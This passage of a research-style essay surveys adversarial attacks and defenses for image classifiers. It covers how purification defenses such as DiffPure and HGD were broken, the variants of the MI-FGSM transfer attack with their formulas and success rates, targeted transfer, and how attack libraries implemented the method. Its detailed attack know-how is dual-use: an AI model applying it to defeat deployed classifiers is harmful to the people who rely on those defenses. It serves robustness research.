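Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with attacks that computed gradients through the whole purification process. Storing every denoising step would have required too much memory, so they computed the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the process. At a budget of 4 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure was 40.9% accurate, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they compared it with. They used a sample of 512 images because the attacks required so much computation.

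Randomness made a large difference in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the random version of the denoising process had 70.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.9% for a deterministic version, although both did about equally well on clean images. Nie and colleagues suggested that randomness makes the system more robust. But randomness also makes attacks harder to carry out properly, so some of the gain may have been what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity.

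Later attackers found evidence for this second possibility. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed earlier failures against diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness, and presented an attack that overcame all three. *FlowPure* (2025) reported that researchers had often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, and that the DiffHammer attack had since surpassed earlier methods. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, concluded that adaptive attacks can break such defenses by sending gradients back through the full chain of denoising steps. The same method defeated HGD, which involves a much shorter computation.

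*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined BPDA attacks that save computation by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, so the attack succeeds against them. The approximation fails for diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images considerably. The same study found that purifiers seldom restore the original image and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation, much as TSAIL had found with HGD's noisy outputs.

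Diffusion purification has kept some accuracy under attack in some tests. *NADD* (2026) reports 44.23% on ImageNet in its developers' own tests and claims a record for both purification and adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported a slightly higher figure, 44.4%, in 2022 for DiffPure with a larger classifier. The two tests may differ in their attacks and classifiers, but a claimed record below the 2022 result fits the view that the early figures were too high.

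### HGD in recent papers

Some recent papers still describe HGD without mentioning that it was broken. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats TSAIL's claim of greater robustness to white-box attacks and mentions the contest victory, but its entry on HGD omits that two groups had reduced the defense's accuracy to zero seven years earlier. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists HGD first in its overview of defenses and also leaves out the successful attacks. It describes HGD as a network trained to restore clean images, which fits the pixel-guided denoiser better.

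## Later comparisons of transfer attacks

Researchers soon broke HGD, the contest's winning denoising defense, but kept building on the momentum attack, MI-FGSM. Between 2018 and 2021, four papers each changed a different part of the MI-FGSM update and measured the gain. They often tested their attacks on HGD, so their results also show how well it resists newer attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

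### Four changes to the update

All four successors keep MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients and move each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of its entry in that sum, but they change how the attacker obtains the gradient.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, computed the gradient on randomly altered inputs. Half the time, their attack resizes the image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels a side and pads it with zeros to 330. Cihang Xie's team had come second in the contest using almost the same operation as a defense. In an attack, the resizing and padding work like data augmentation in training. Perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions work poorly on the altered copies, so the attack favors perturbations that tolerate small changes.

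Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted to fool defended networks in particular. They noticed that these networks base their labels on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted to an ordinary surrogate can miss the parts that matter. Their attack raises the loss on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once:

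$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big)$$

Here *T*ᵢⱼ shifts the image by *i* pixels in one direction and *j* in the other, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, this would take 225 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted picture, so one gradient can stand in for all of them. Shifting that gradient by each amount and averaging the results is the same as blurring it with a 15-by-15 kernel *W*:

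$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

In the contest, toshi_k had already blurred his gradients.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, proposed two changes. The first, which they took from a 1983 optimization method by Yurii Nesterov, computes the gradient at a point ahead of the current image, *x*ₜ + αμ*g*ₜ, in the direction the running sum is about to take it. If the sum is overshooting, the gradient there corrects it one step earlier. (Taken literally, the formula hardly moves the image, because the entries of a normalized running sum average less than 0.0001. The program probably scaled them differently.)

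Their second change averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Lin and colleagues had found that a classifier's average loss barely changes when the pixel values are multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. Each darker copy can therefore act as an extra surrogate without the attacker needing another model, although the darkest copy is outside the range they tested.

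Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, corrected each gradient with information from around the previous image:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t \rVert_1}$$

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x J(x_t + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

Each *r*ᵢ randomly changes every pixel value by up to 24 when the budget is 16. The correction *v* is the average gradient nearby minus the gradient at the current image. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +5 at the current image but averages −1 nearby. The correction is then −6, so if the next gradient is also about +5, the attack adds about −1 to the sum instead of +5. In effect, the attack follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss.

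The next table lists success rates in percent when the attacker had access only to Inception v3. The perturbation budget was 15 for random inputs and 16 for the rest.

| Change | Added to | Unseen network | Before | After | Gradients per step | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | MI-FGSM | Inception v4 | 36.6 | 63.9 | 1 | Xie and colleagues |
| Image shifts | MI-FGSM | Inception v3, three-model ensemble training | 20.5 | 35.8 | 1 | Dong and colleagues |
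| Look-ahead | MI-FGSM | Inception v4 | 43.6 | 51.7 | 1 | Wang and He |
| Darker copies | Look-ahead | Inception v4 | 52.6 | 76.0 | 5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Variance tuning | MI-FGSM | Inception v4 | 43.6 | 71.7 | 21 | Wang and He |

Randomizing the inputs gave one of the largest gains with almost no extra computation. Variance tuning gained about as much but needs 21 times as many gradients. With variance tuning on the same eight networks, TSAIL's non-targeted entry would have needed about two and a half hours per batch instead of seven minutes. Look-ahead was the weakest of the changes. It changed MI-FGSM's success rate on the three ensemble-trained networks by less than half a percentage point when the attacker used Inception v3 to craft the examples.

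Xie and colleagues also tested momentum independently and found that it raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 36.6%, a gain of 22 points compared with the 26 TSAIL had reported. Random inputs without momentum did about as well, at 35.5%. On ensemble-trained hold-out models, with six surrogates, momentum raised success rates by about three quarters, whereas TSAIL had reported at least a doubling. Random inputs alone did considerably better on these models than momentum alone, for instance 36.3% against 22.8% on the Inception v3 with three-model ensemble training.

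### The contest as a test bed

Dong and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on 1,000 images from the competition, now known as the ImageNet-compatible dataset, and later work on targeted attacks uses the same set. Researchers also began routinely testing new attacks against the competition's three best defenses.

Xie and colleagues came closest to rerunning the contest. They rebuilt the top three defenses and attacked 5,000 images using TSAIL's eight surrogate models, weights and 10 steps. They drew the perturbation budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. These are the success rates in percent.

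| Attack | TSAIL's defense | Runner-up | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| I-FGSM with random inputs | 22.7 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| MI-FGSM with random inputs | 20.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 |

Xie and colleagues reported that the average success rate rose from 66.4% to 73.0%. That average includes three baseline networks that were also surrogates, which every version of the attack fooled more than 90% of the time. On the three real defenses alone, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%.

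Momentum did almost nothing against TSAIL's own defense, and it slightly reduced the effect of random inputs there. TSAIL's attack officially scored 13.6% against this defense in the contest, a result that Xie and colleagues also list. This matches the attack's worst-case score, so the defense that best resisted the winning attack was evidently the same team's denoiser. TSAIL had trained the denoiser on images computed from the eight networks that its attack used as surrogates. The low worst-case score is therefore weaker evidence of a general weakness in the attack than it seemed.

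HGD was vulnerable to the newer attacks. The table shows the percentage of images it mislabeled at a perturbation budget of 16. The single-surrogate attacks used Inception v3, and the four-surrogate attacks used only ordinary networks.

| Attack | One surrogate | Four surrogates | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 6.9 | 38.6 | Dong and colleagues |
| MI-FGSM with image shifts | 25.7 | 73.3 | Dong and colleagues |
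| Image shifts and random inputs | 38.3 | 82.6 | Dong and colleagues |
| The same with look-ahead and darker copies | 50.4 | 91.3 | Wang and He |
| The same with variance tuning as well | 73.4 | 94.7 | Wang and He |

Unlike the groups that broke the denoiser in 2018, none of these attackers computed gradients through it. They stayed within the contest's largest budget and used only undefended networks. Their success damages TSAIL's case for HGD more than the white-box results do, because TSAIL had argued that black-box attacks were the ones that mattered in practice. HGD's contest score depended on the attacks available in 2017, as well as on the attackers not knowing the defense. The other leading defenses did no better. The strongest attack in the table fooled the runner-up's defense 92.4% of the time and the third-placed team's 93.4%.

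### How much of the progress survives equal settings

Changes that each improve an attack a lot on their own often add less when combined. Variance tuning added 28 points to the success rate of plain MI-FGSM on Inception v4. When Wang and He added it to an attack that already used random inputs, image shifts and darker copies, success on that model rose only from 85.4% to 88.6%. The gain was larger on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, from 45.2% to 64.7%. Adding look-ahead to the same combined attack lowered success on Inception v4 from 85.4% to 84.1%. Against nine advanced defenses, with four surrogates, the combined attack averaged 83.5% with look-ahead and 85.1% with TSAIL's original momentum update.

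Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Lin and colleagues reported that their full combination fooled HGD 96.1% of the time. Wang and He measured 91.3% for what appears to be the same combination, and 94.7% after adding variance tuning. A reader who compared only the 96.1% and 94.7% figures would conclude that Wang and He's 2021 attack was weaker than its predecessor. By contrast, the rates for MI-FGSM alone against HGD were almost the same in tests by Lin and colleagues (36.9%) and Dong and colleagues (38.6%).

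Two studies from 2025 criticize how researchers test transfer attacks, with opposite implications. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the tests make attacks look too weak because the attackers use only undefended surrogates. It models attack and defense as a game, in which letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate increased the expected damage to accuracy by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. The ensemble tests by Dong, Lin, Wang and their co-authors all used four undefended networks. TSAIL's contest entry had included four adversarially trained ones, so in this respect the 2017 attack was more realistic than the research that followed.

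*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that many experiments make attacks look too strong because the surrogate and the target share training data and class labels, while a true black-box attacker should know nothing about the target in advance. This objection applies to nearly all the results in this section, since the classifiers all learned the same 1,000 ImageNet categories. Xie and colleagues suspected that transfer works because networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries. If so, success rates against a company's privately trained classifier could be much lower.

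Neither criticism obviously favors one attack over another, so the ranking of the methods may be more reliable than the percentages. MI-FGSM alone now ranks well below the combined attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests with four surrogates, it fooled six advanced defenses 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for their best combination. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline and as a component of other attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, still cites it alongside the attacks based on random inputs and image shifts. Researchers also use momentum-based attacks to test vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, since the update needs only a surrogate whose gradient the attacker can compute.

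Work on the update rule itself has continued too. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, name nine momentum-based successors to MI-FGSM and object to a feature that they say all such attacks share, the sign function. It discards the size of each entry, and methods that use it can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. MI-FGSM also has to fix the number of steps in advance, because that number determines the step size. Their attack, AdaMI, divides each entry of the running sum by a measure of how large that entry has recently been:

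$$u_{t+1} = \beta\, u_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = P\left(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{u_{t+1} + \delta}}\right)$$

The calculation is separate for each pixel value. The small constant δ prevents division by zero, and *P* moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If β is 0 and δ is negligible, each entry is divided by its own size, which leaves only its sign, as in MI-FGSM. With β = 0.5, an entry that used to be around 1 and has fallen to 0.2 produces a step of about 0.28 instead of 1. TSAIL's targeted attack had replaced the sign function for a similar reason, using a rule with five possible moves.

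Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges on convex problems, but a classifier's loss is not convex, so the proof does not cover real attacks. They also report better transfer, and say that a related version, AdaNCS, transfers best of all the optimization-based attacks they know of. The inventors are judging their own method, as TSAIL did in 2017, and the overlap among earlier improvements is a reason to wait for an outside test.

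### Targeted attacks after 2017

TSAIL, FatFingers and Huang had all found that targeted examples almost never transferred. Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson disputed the general conclusion in *On Success and Simplicity*. They found that simple targeted attacks transfer surprisingly well without extra data or training if run for long enough. Most researchers had stopped after a few iterations, before the attack converged. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that even I-FGSM can reach high targeted transfer when combined with simple transfer methods.

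Zhao, Liu and Larson also replaced the loss. The usual targeted loss is −log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability of the chosen label. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x l_t + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\, \nabla_x l_j$$

where *l*ⱼ is the logit of category *j*. The probabilities of the other labels add up to 1 − *p*ₜ, so the whole gradient shrinks toward zero as the surrogate becomes sure of the chosen label. At *p*ₜ = 0.99, little is left to guide further steps, although the image may be nowhere near fooling another network. The simpler loss is just −*l*ₜ, as *Everywhere Attack* (2025) writes it. Its gradient has no such factor, so the attack keeps raising the chosen label's score. Normalizing each gradient, as MI-FGSM does, would also cancel the shrinking factor with a single surrogate. In that case any benefit of the new loss has to come from the different direction of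 its gradient.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows the effect of longer runs on the contest's 1,000 images. It tested this loss on 12 pairings of surrogate and target, always with momentum, image shifts and random inputs. The table gives the targeted success rate in percent for three of these pairings, chosen by their results after 300 steps.

| Pairing | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
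| Highest | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Near the middle | 3.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Running longer at least doubled the rate in each of these pairings. TSAIL could not have done this in the contest, because its targeted attack used most of the time limit on at most 100 gradients per image. Even with a single surrogate, 300 steps would have gone well over the limit. The loss, the input changes and the choice of networks must also have contributed, since the best pairing reached 31.4% after only 20 steps.

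Success depends heavily on the networks involved. In half of the 12 pairings, it stayed below 11% even after 300 steps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a similar spread with the older loss. Examples computed on a ResNet-50 produced the chosen label 44.9% of the time on a DenseNet-121, but only 3.9% on Inception v3. Fine-tuning the finished examples and averaging over the course of the fine-tuning raised these rates to 66.3% and 13.6%. Defenders in 2017 had often built on Inception v3 or on adversarially trained networks, which are even harder to attack.

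The 2017 teams therefore described their own situation correctly, but their description does not hold in general. TSAIL's decision to focus on networks that defenders were likely to use was sound under a five-second limit. An attacker today with more time and a suitable surrogate need not give up on targeted transfer.

### Why momentum helps, reconsidered

In the momentum paper, Dong and his co-authors argued that momentum carries an image past poor local maxima, where it would fool only the surrogate. Lin and colleagues started from this explanation when developing their own methods, as did Wang and He. Their higher success rates are consistent with it, but also with almost any other explanation in which the attacker avoids exploiting the surrogate's peculiarities. On Inception v4, random inputs worked as well as momentum without changing how the attack accumulates its gradients.

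Wang and He's experiments offer better evidence for a related idea, that examples transfer when they lie on a broad maximum of the loss rather than a narrow one. Averaging the gradient over a neighborhood removes narrow peaks, and it raised transfer even when the neighborhood was only a fifth as wide as the budget. Success against ordinary networks peaked when the neighborhood was one and a half times as wide as the budget, while success against adversarially trained networks was still rising at that width. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) builds a theory and an attack on the same idea, with the sign of the loss reversed so that a flat maximum becomes a flat minimum. To explain MI-FGSM by flatness, someone would also have to show that momentum leads to flatter regions than I-FGSM reaches.

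The third possibility is that momentum simply uses more of the perturbation budget. A result from Xie and colleagues fits this well, although they did not present it as a test. They ran their random-input attack with and without momentum at a fixed step of 1 and a budget of 15, and increased the number of steps from 15 to 31. With 31 steps, a pixel can take eight steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge of its budget, whereas with 15 every step must be in the right direction. The advantage of momentum shrank as the runs grew longer, as expected if part of that advantage comes from larger perturbations. However, longer runs also average over more random inputs, which may steady the attack in the same way as momentum.

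Perturbation size does not explain the later gains as easily. MI-FGSM and its variance-tuned version take steps of equal length and both follow a running sum of gradients, so their perturbations are probably similar in size, yet their success rates on Inception v4 differed by 28 points. Tao and colleagues observe that attacks without momentum tend to produce less visible changes, which is consistent with the size explanation, but they also claim that AdaMI transfers better while being harder to see. If independent researchers confirm this claim, attackers can improve transfer without making the perturbation larger, and the direction of the steps must matter more than TSAIL could establish from its own experiments.

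## The record in software: how the methods entered Western libraries

Researchers who test a classifier against adversarial examples can take the attacks from a software library instead of programming them. The libraries CleverHans and Foolbox included the Tsinghua team's momentum attack, MI-FGSM, by 2018. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) added it around 2022. The team's denoiser, HGD, was not in the 2018 version of CleverHans, whose only defense was adversarial training.

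### CleverHans and the winning team's own code

Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University and others maintained the CleverHans library as a common reference for attacks. They argued that test results are hard to compare without one, because a classifier that does well under attack may be robust or may only have faced a badly programmed attack. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues first published their report on the library in 2016. The updated edition, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describes it as it stood in 2018.

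MI-FGSM is one of the 11 attacks in that edition, under the name "momentum iterative method". Papernot and colleagues write that it won both attack tracks of the contest when applied to an ensemble of models. They describe momentum as a way to accelerate gradient descent and do not mention transfer, TSAIL's reason for using it.

Yinpeng Dong is one of the report's 26 authors. Dong and colleagues write in the description of their contest code that they also implemented the attack in CleverHans, so the library's version very probably came from the winning team. The report lists Dong at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, apparently by mistake, since he and his co-authors give their affiliation in the momentum paper as Tsinghua University in Beijing.

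The other authors include the contest organizers Goodfellow and Kurakin, and Cihang Xie from the runner-up defense team. The attack's inventors supplied its code to a library that the contest's organizers helped to run, so its inclusion in CleverHans is not an independent judgment of its quality. It does show that the organizers thought the attack worth keeping as a reference. The field was also open enough that CleverHans, free software sponsored by Google and the US Army Research Laboratory, included code from a team in Beijing.

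Code had already moved in the other direction, from library to contest. The contest's sample programs came from CleverHans, and toshi-k built all three of his entries on them. His non-targeted attack extended the library's basic iterative method, its version of I-FGSM, and came fifth. His targeted attack came ninth and his defense 23rd.

### Foolbox: added, dropped and restored

Foolbox comes from Matthias Bethge's laboratory at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists the "Momentum Iterative Method" among the additions in version 1.2.0, from 2018. Jonas Rauber, Foolbox's main developer, was also an author of the CleverHans report, so the two projects were not fully independent.

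In 2020, the developers rewrote Foolbox from scratch as version 3.0.0 and seem to have left out the momentum attack. The list of attacks in Foolbox's documentation omits it but includes the pointwise attack, which the developers added in version 3.3.2, dated 8 March 2022 (Foolbox, 2022). The momentum attack returned in version 3.3.4, around 2024, as MIFGSM, according to the release notes reproduced by Safety CLI.

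The momentum attack was thus probably absent for about four years. The developers evidently did not consider it urgent, since they restored other attacks sooner. HopSkipJump, which works without gradients, came back in version 3.1.0, only months after the rewrite.

### ART: a late addition and a possible bug

IBM developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and moved it to LF AI, an open-source foundation, in July 2020. Version 1.11.0, from around 2022, added the attack under the name MomentumIterativeMethod, according to Trusted-AI's release notes, *ART 1.11.0*. The same version added momentum as an option in ART's projected gradient descent attacks.

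In April 2024, a user reported in *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method* (eliegoudout, 2024) that the new attack might not be using momentum. According to the report, the program relied on one function to change the stored running sum "in place", which did not always work and apparently failed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software.

If a program makes a new copy of the gradient sum instead of updating the stored one, the stored sum stays at zero. Each step then uses only the current gradient, and the attack is the same as I-FGSM. A user would be unlikely to notice this when attacking a known model, because both methods succeed almost every time. The difference would appear only when adversarial examples made on one model were used against another.

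The user suggested testing the attack with another decay factor. If an attack produces the same images with μ = 0 and μ = 1, its momentum is not working.

Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0*, the notes for a later release, lists a fix for a second problem from the same bug report, which affected perturbations measured in norms other than L2 and L∞, but does not mention the running sum. The report of missing momentum remains one user's claim, but it illustrates the concern behind CleverHans that a classifier may look more robust than it is because the library's attack is weaker than its name suggests. The CleverHans developers had a rule to raise the first digit of the version number whenever a bug fix changed any benchmark result, so that researchers would know not to compare results from before and after the fix.

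### How the default settings change the attack

A user who specifies only a model and some images gets the library's default settings. The table converts these settings to the 0 to 255 pixel scale, assuming the user's pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column divides the combined length of all steps by the budget. Torchattacks is another collection of attacks, written for PyTorch.

| Version | Budget | Step size | Steps | μ | Total step length ÷ budget |
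|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's main experiments | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| CleverHans | 76.5 | 15.3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | 76.5 (initial value) | 15.3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Torchattacks | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

The CleverHans source code and Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* use identical numerical settings. The budget and step size do not come from TSAIL's experiments, so they were probably copied from one library to the other. Both libraries start from the original image, as TSAIL did, rather than from a random point.

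A budget of 76.5 is almost five times the contest's maximum. Budgets this large are common in tests on handwritten digits, where most pixels are plain black or white, but the change would be obvious on a photograph, so anyone testing an ImageNet classifier has to set a smaller budget. Torchattacks has a default much better suited to photographs.

TSAIL's step size is small enough that a pixel needs all ten steps to reach the edge of its budget. The CleverHans step is twice as large relative to the budget, so a pixel needs only five steps and can reach the edge even if two of its ten steps go in the wrong direction. ARES, Tsinghua's own library, leaves room for more wrong steps, with 20 steps of size 1 for a budget of 4.

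Larger steps help I-FGSM too, because more of its pixels can then reach the edge of the perturbation budget. If part of momentum's advantage comes from using more of that budget, the advantage should be smaller at these settings than TSAIL reported. Foolbox's defaults also make a direct comparison slightly unfair, because its basic iterative method takes steps of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale and its momentum attack takes steps of 0.06.

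**Normalization.** TSAIL's formula divides each gradient by its L1 norm, while CleverHans divides it by the average absolute value of its entries. For a contest image with 268,203 values, the CleverHans result is 268,203 times as large:

$$\frac{\nabla_x J}{\frac{1}{n}\lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_1} = n\,\frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_1}, \qquad n = 268{,}203$$

This makes no difference to MI-FGSM, because every gradient grows by the same factor, so the running sum does too and its signs stay the same. It does matter for the look-ahead attack of Lin and colleagues. The look-ahead is negligible with TSAIL's formula but averages about one full step after the first gradient with the CleverHans version, so Lin and colleagues may have programmed their attack that way.

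By default, Foolbox 2.3.0 ran the attack at up to 20 different budgets to find the smallest one that worked, and it stopped each run as soon as the model returned a wrong label. This is useful for measuring how much change a known model can withstand, but it weakens a transfer attack. If a change of 2 is enough to fool the surrogate, Foolbox returns an image with a change of about 2, even if the attacker could have used 16. The smaller change would transfer much less often. To reproduce the contest attack, a user must turn off both the search and the early stop.

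Each program in CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks takes a single model. A user can attack several models at once, as TSAIL did, by writing a small program that wraps them as a single model, but has to know that this is worth doing. Running a library with its default settings misses the gain from extra surrogate models, which in TSAIL's tests was larger than the gain from momentum.

According to a comment in the CleverHans code, the method won both attack tracks. For targeted attacks, however, the code only reverses the sign of the loss and still moves every pixel by the same distance, whereas TSAIL's targeted entry used variable steps. A targeted attack run in CleverHans therefore uses the team's general idea, but not the update rule that won the targeted track.

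Because of these differences, "MI-FGSM from a library" doesn't fully describe an experiment. Two researchers could use the attack with μ = 1 and 10 steps and get very different transfer rates if one used a single surrogate and Foolbox's search while the other used eight surrogates and the full budget.

### Why an attack is easier to put in a library than HGD

Papernot and colleagues, explaining where their library keeps its defenses, wrote that "all defenses currently proposed modify the learning algorithm used to train the model". That was not true of HGD or the runner-up's random resizing, which both leave the classifier's training unchanged. The sentence may have been left over from an earlier edition of the report, but the group almost certainly knew of HGD, because it included Nicholas Carlini and Jonathan Uesato, who had each helped to break it that year. CleverHans 2.1.0 included SPSA,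 the attack that Uesato and colleagues had used against defenses without a usable gradient.

HGD was harder to add to a library than the momentum attack, which takes a few dozen lines of code in CleverHans, needs no training, and works on any classifier whose gradient the library can compute. HGD needs a second network, already trained on adversarial images. One set of trained weights could have served several users with ImageNet classifiers, but someone working with medical scans or small digit images would have had to generate new adversarial images and train again. CleverHans provided neither test data nor image preparation, so a denoiser trained for one kind of image would not have suited the library.

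The compute needed for training can't be the whole explanation, since CleverHans included adversarial training, which takes more compute than HGD. For this method, the library supplied a loss function, the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on adversarial ones, and left the training to the user. A developer could have offered HGD's loss in the same way, together with a standard U-net.

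The white-box failure was probably the stronger reason for leaving HGD out, though this is an inference, because Papernot and colleagues did not explain the omission. An attack that often fails can still be useful in a library, since every success reveals a weakness in the model under test. MI-FGSM therefore remains useful although newer attacks transfer better. A developer who installs a defense, however, relies on it against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Including a defense among those recommended after an ordinary attack has completely defeated it could mislead users.

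Other libraries supported published defenses. ART has 29 defense modules, by LF AI's count, and its developers still add new ones. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.19.0* introduces BEYOND, which tries to detect adversarial images. From version 1.8.0, Foolbox let users load models and defenses directly from public code repositories. This suits a defense like HGD much better than a few lines in a shared library would. TSAIL had already published its denoiser's code and trained weights, so someone would only have needed to write a wrapper in Foolbox's format.

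### What the software record says about use

Inclusion in a library means that people can run an attack without writing the code themselves and that the developers considered it worth including. It doesn't show how many people run it. Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* lists 4,305 downloads of Foolbox in one month and 132 code repositories that depend on it. Those figures cover the entire package, which contains dozens of attacks, and can't be divided among them. Automatic installations can also inflate download counts.

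The four-year gap in Foolbox also shows that a library's contents can be a poor guide to what researchers use. While the current version of Foolbox apparently had no momentum attack, Wang and He published their variance-tuned version of MI-FGSM in 2021, and others kept using the original as a baseline. They must have used their own code, TSAIL's, or another library. The method's absence from Foolbox did not mean that the field had abandoned it, and its return in 2024 need not mean that demand had grown.

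The libraries also differ in how well they are maintained. ART remains active. Release Alert's *adversarial robustness toolbox* lists 67 releases, about one every five weeks, and the newest by mid-2026 was version 1.20.1. About 6,000 users have bookmarked the project on GitHub. Foolbox has had no release since version 3.3.4, which restored the momentum attack, and Ecosyste.ms found no changes to its code in the most recent year it examined. People can still install Foolbox, but it may eventually stop working with new software.

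Published experiments would be better evidence of use than downloads or bookmarks. Papernot and colleagues asked researchers to report the library version, the attack and every setting they chose. Where researchers followed that advice, a reader can tell whether they ran the momentum attack and how closely it matched TSAIL's version.

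## People and institutions: what the win did for adversarial machine learning in China

TSAIL was studying adversarial examples before it entered Google Brain's contest. In June 2017, a month before the contest opened, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and a co-author posted a method for detecting adversarial images. In August, during the development rounds, Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su, Zhu and Fan Bao posted a study that used adversarial images to examine individual neurons. Dong, Pang and Zhu made up half of the six-person contest team. The win did not start the group's work in the field, but it could have brought the group attention and money, or drawn other Chinese researchers into the field.

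### Research before the contest

The June paper, now titled *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), changes how a classifier trains. Ordinary training raises the probability of the true label but does not control how the rest is divided among the wrong labels. Pang and his co-authors wanted an even division on normal images, so that an uneven division would suggest an adversarial image.

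For a classifier with *L* categories, they defined a reverse label that is 0 for the true category and 1/(*L* − 1) for each other category. They trained the network to match this label, which teaches it to give the true category the lowest score, and then changed the sign of all its logits. With four categories, for example, a network trained this way might return the logits (−6, 2, 2, 2) for an image from the first category. Changing the signs gives (6, −2, −2, −2), so the first category scores highest and the other three tie.

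The detector ignores the most probable label, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. An adversarial image just across the border between two categories tends to leave the original category as a strong second choice, so its entropy is low and the system rejects it. An attacker who knows about the detector has to find an image that gets a wrong label and also spreads the remaining probabilities evenly. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues warned that such attackers can defeat detectors in general.

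In the August paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong and his co-authors used adversarial images mainly as a research tool, to show that what a neuron has learned is often ambiguous because it can respond to unrelated things. They proposed a measure of a neuron's consistency and a form of adversarial training to improve it.

Neither method resembles the momentum attack or the denoiser. The group already had experience with adversarial examples, but it seems to have developed its winning methods for the contest.

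### The team and its backers

The author lists suggest how the team divided the work. Fangzhou Liao and Ming Liang are listed first on *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, and they are most likely the authors it credits with equal contributions. Xiaolin Hu appears to have been its corresponding author. Dong is listed first on the momentum paper, and Zhu is its corresponding author. Su and Jianguo Li, who were not on the contest team, also co-authored that paper, but Liang did not. The division was not strict, because Dong, Liao and Pang co-authored both papers and presented both methods at the conference in December.

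Dong had only just started his doctorate. He finished his bachelor's degree in 2017 and earned his doctorate under Zhu in 2022, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*. Dong's and Pang's university e-mail addresses contain the number 17, and Liao's contains 13. If these numbers are enrollment years, as Dong's seems to be, Pang was also a new graduate student and Liao was four years ahead of them.

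The momentum and denoiser papers acknowledge the same backers:

- the National Natural Science Foundation of China, with five grants
- the Beijing Natural Science Foundation
- the Tsinghua Tiangong Institute for Intelligent Computing
- NVIDIA, the American chip company, through its NVAIL program
- Microsoft Research Asia
- the Tsinghua-Intel Joint Research Institute

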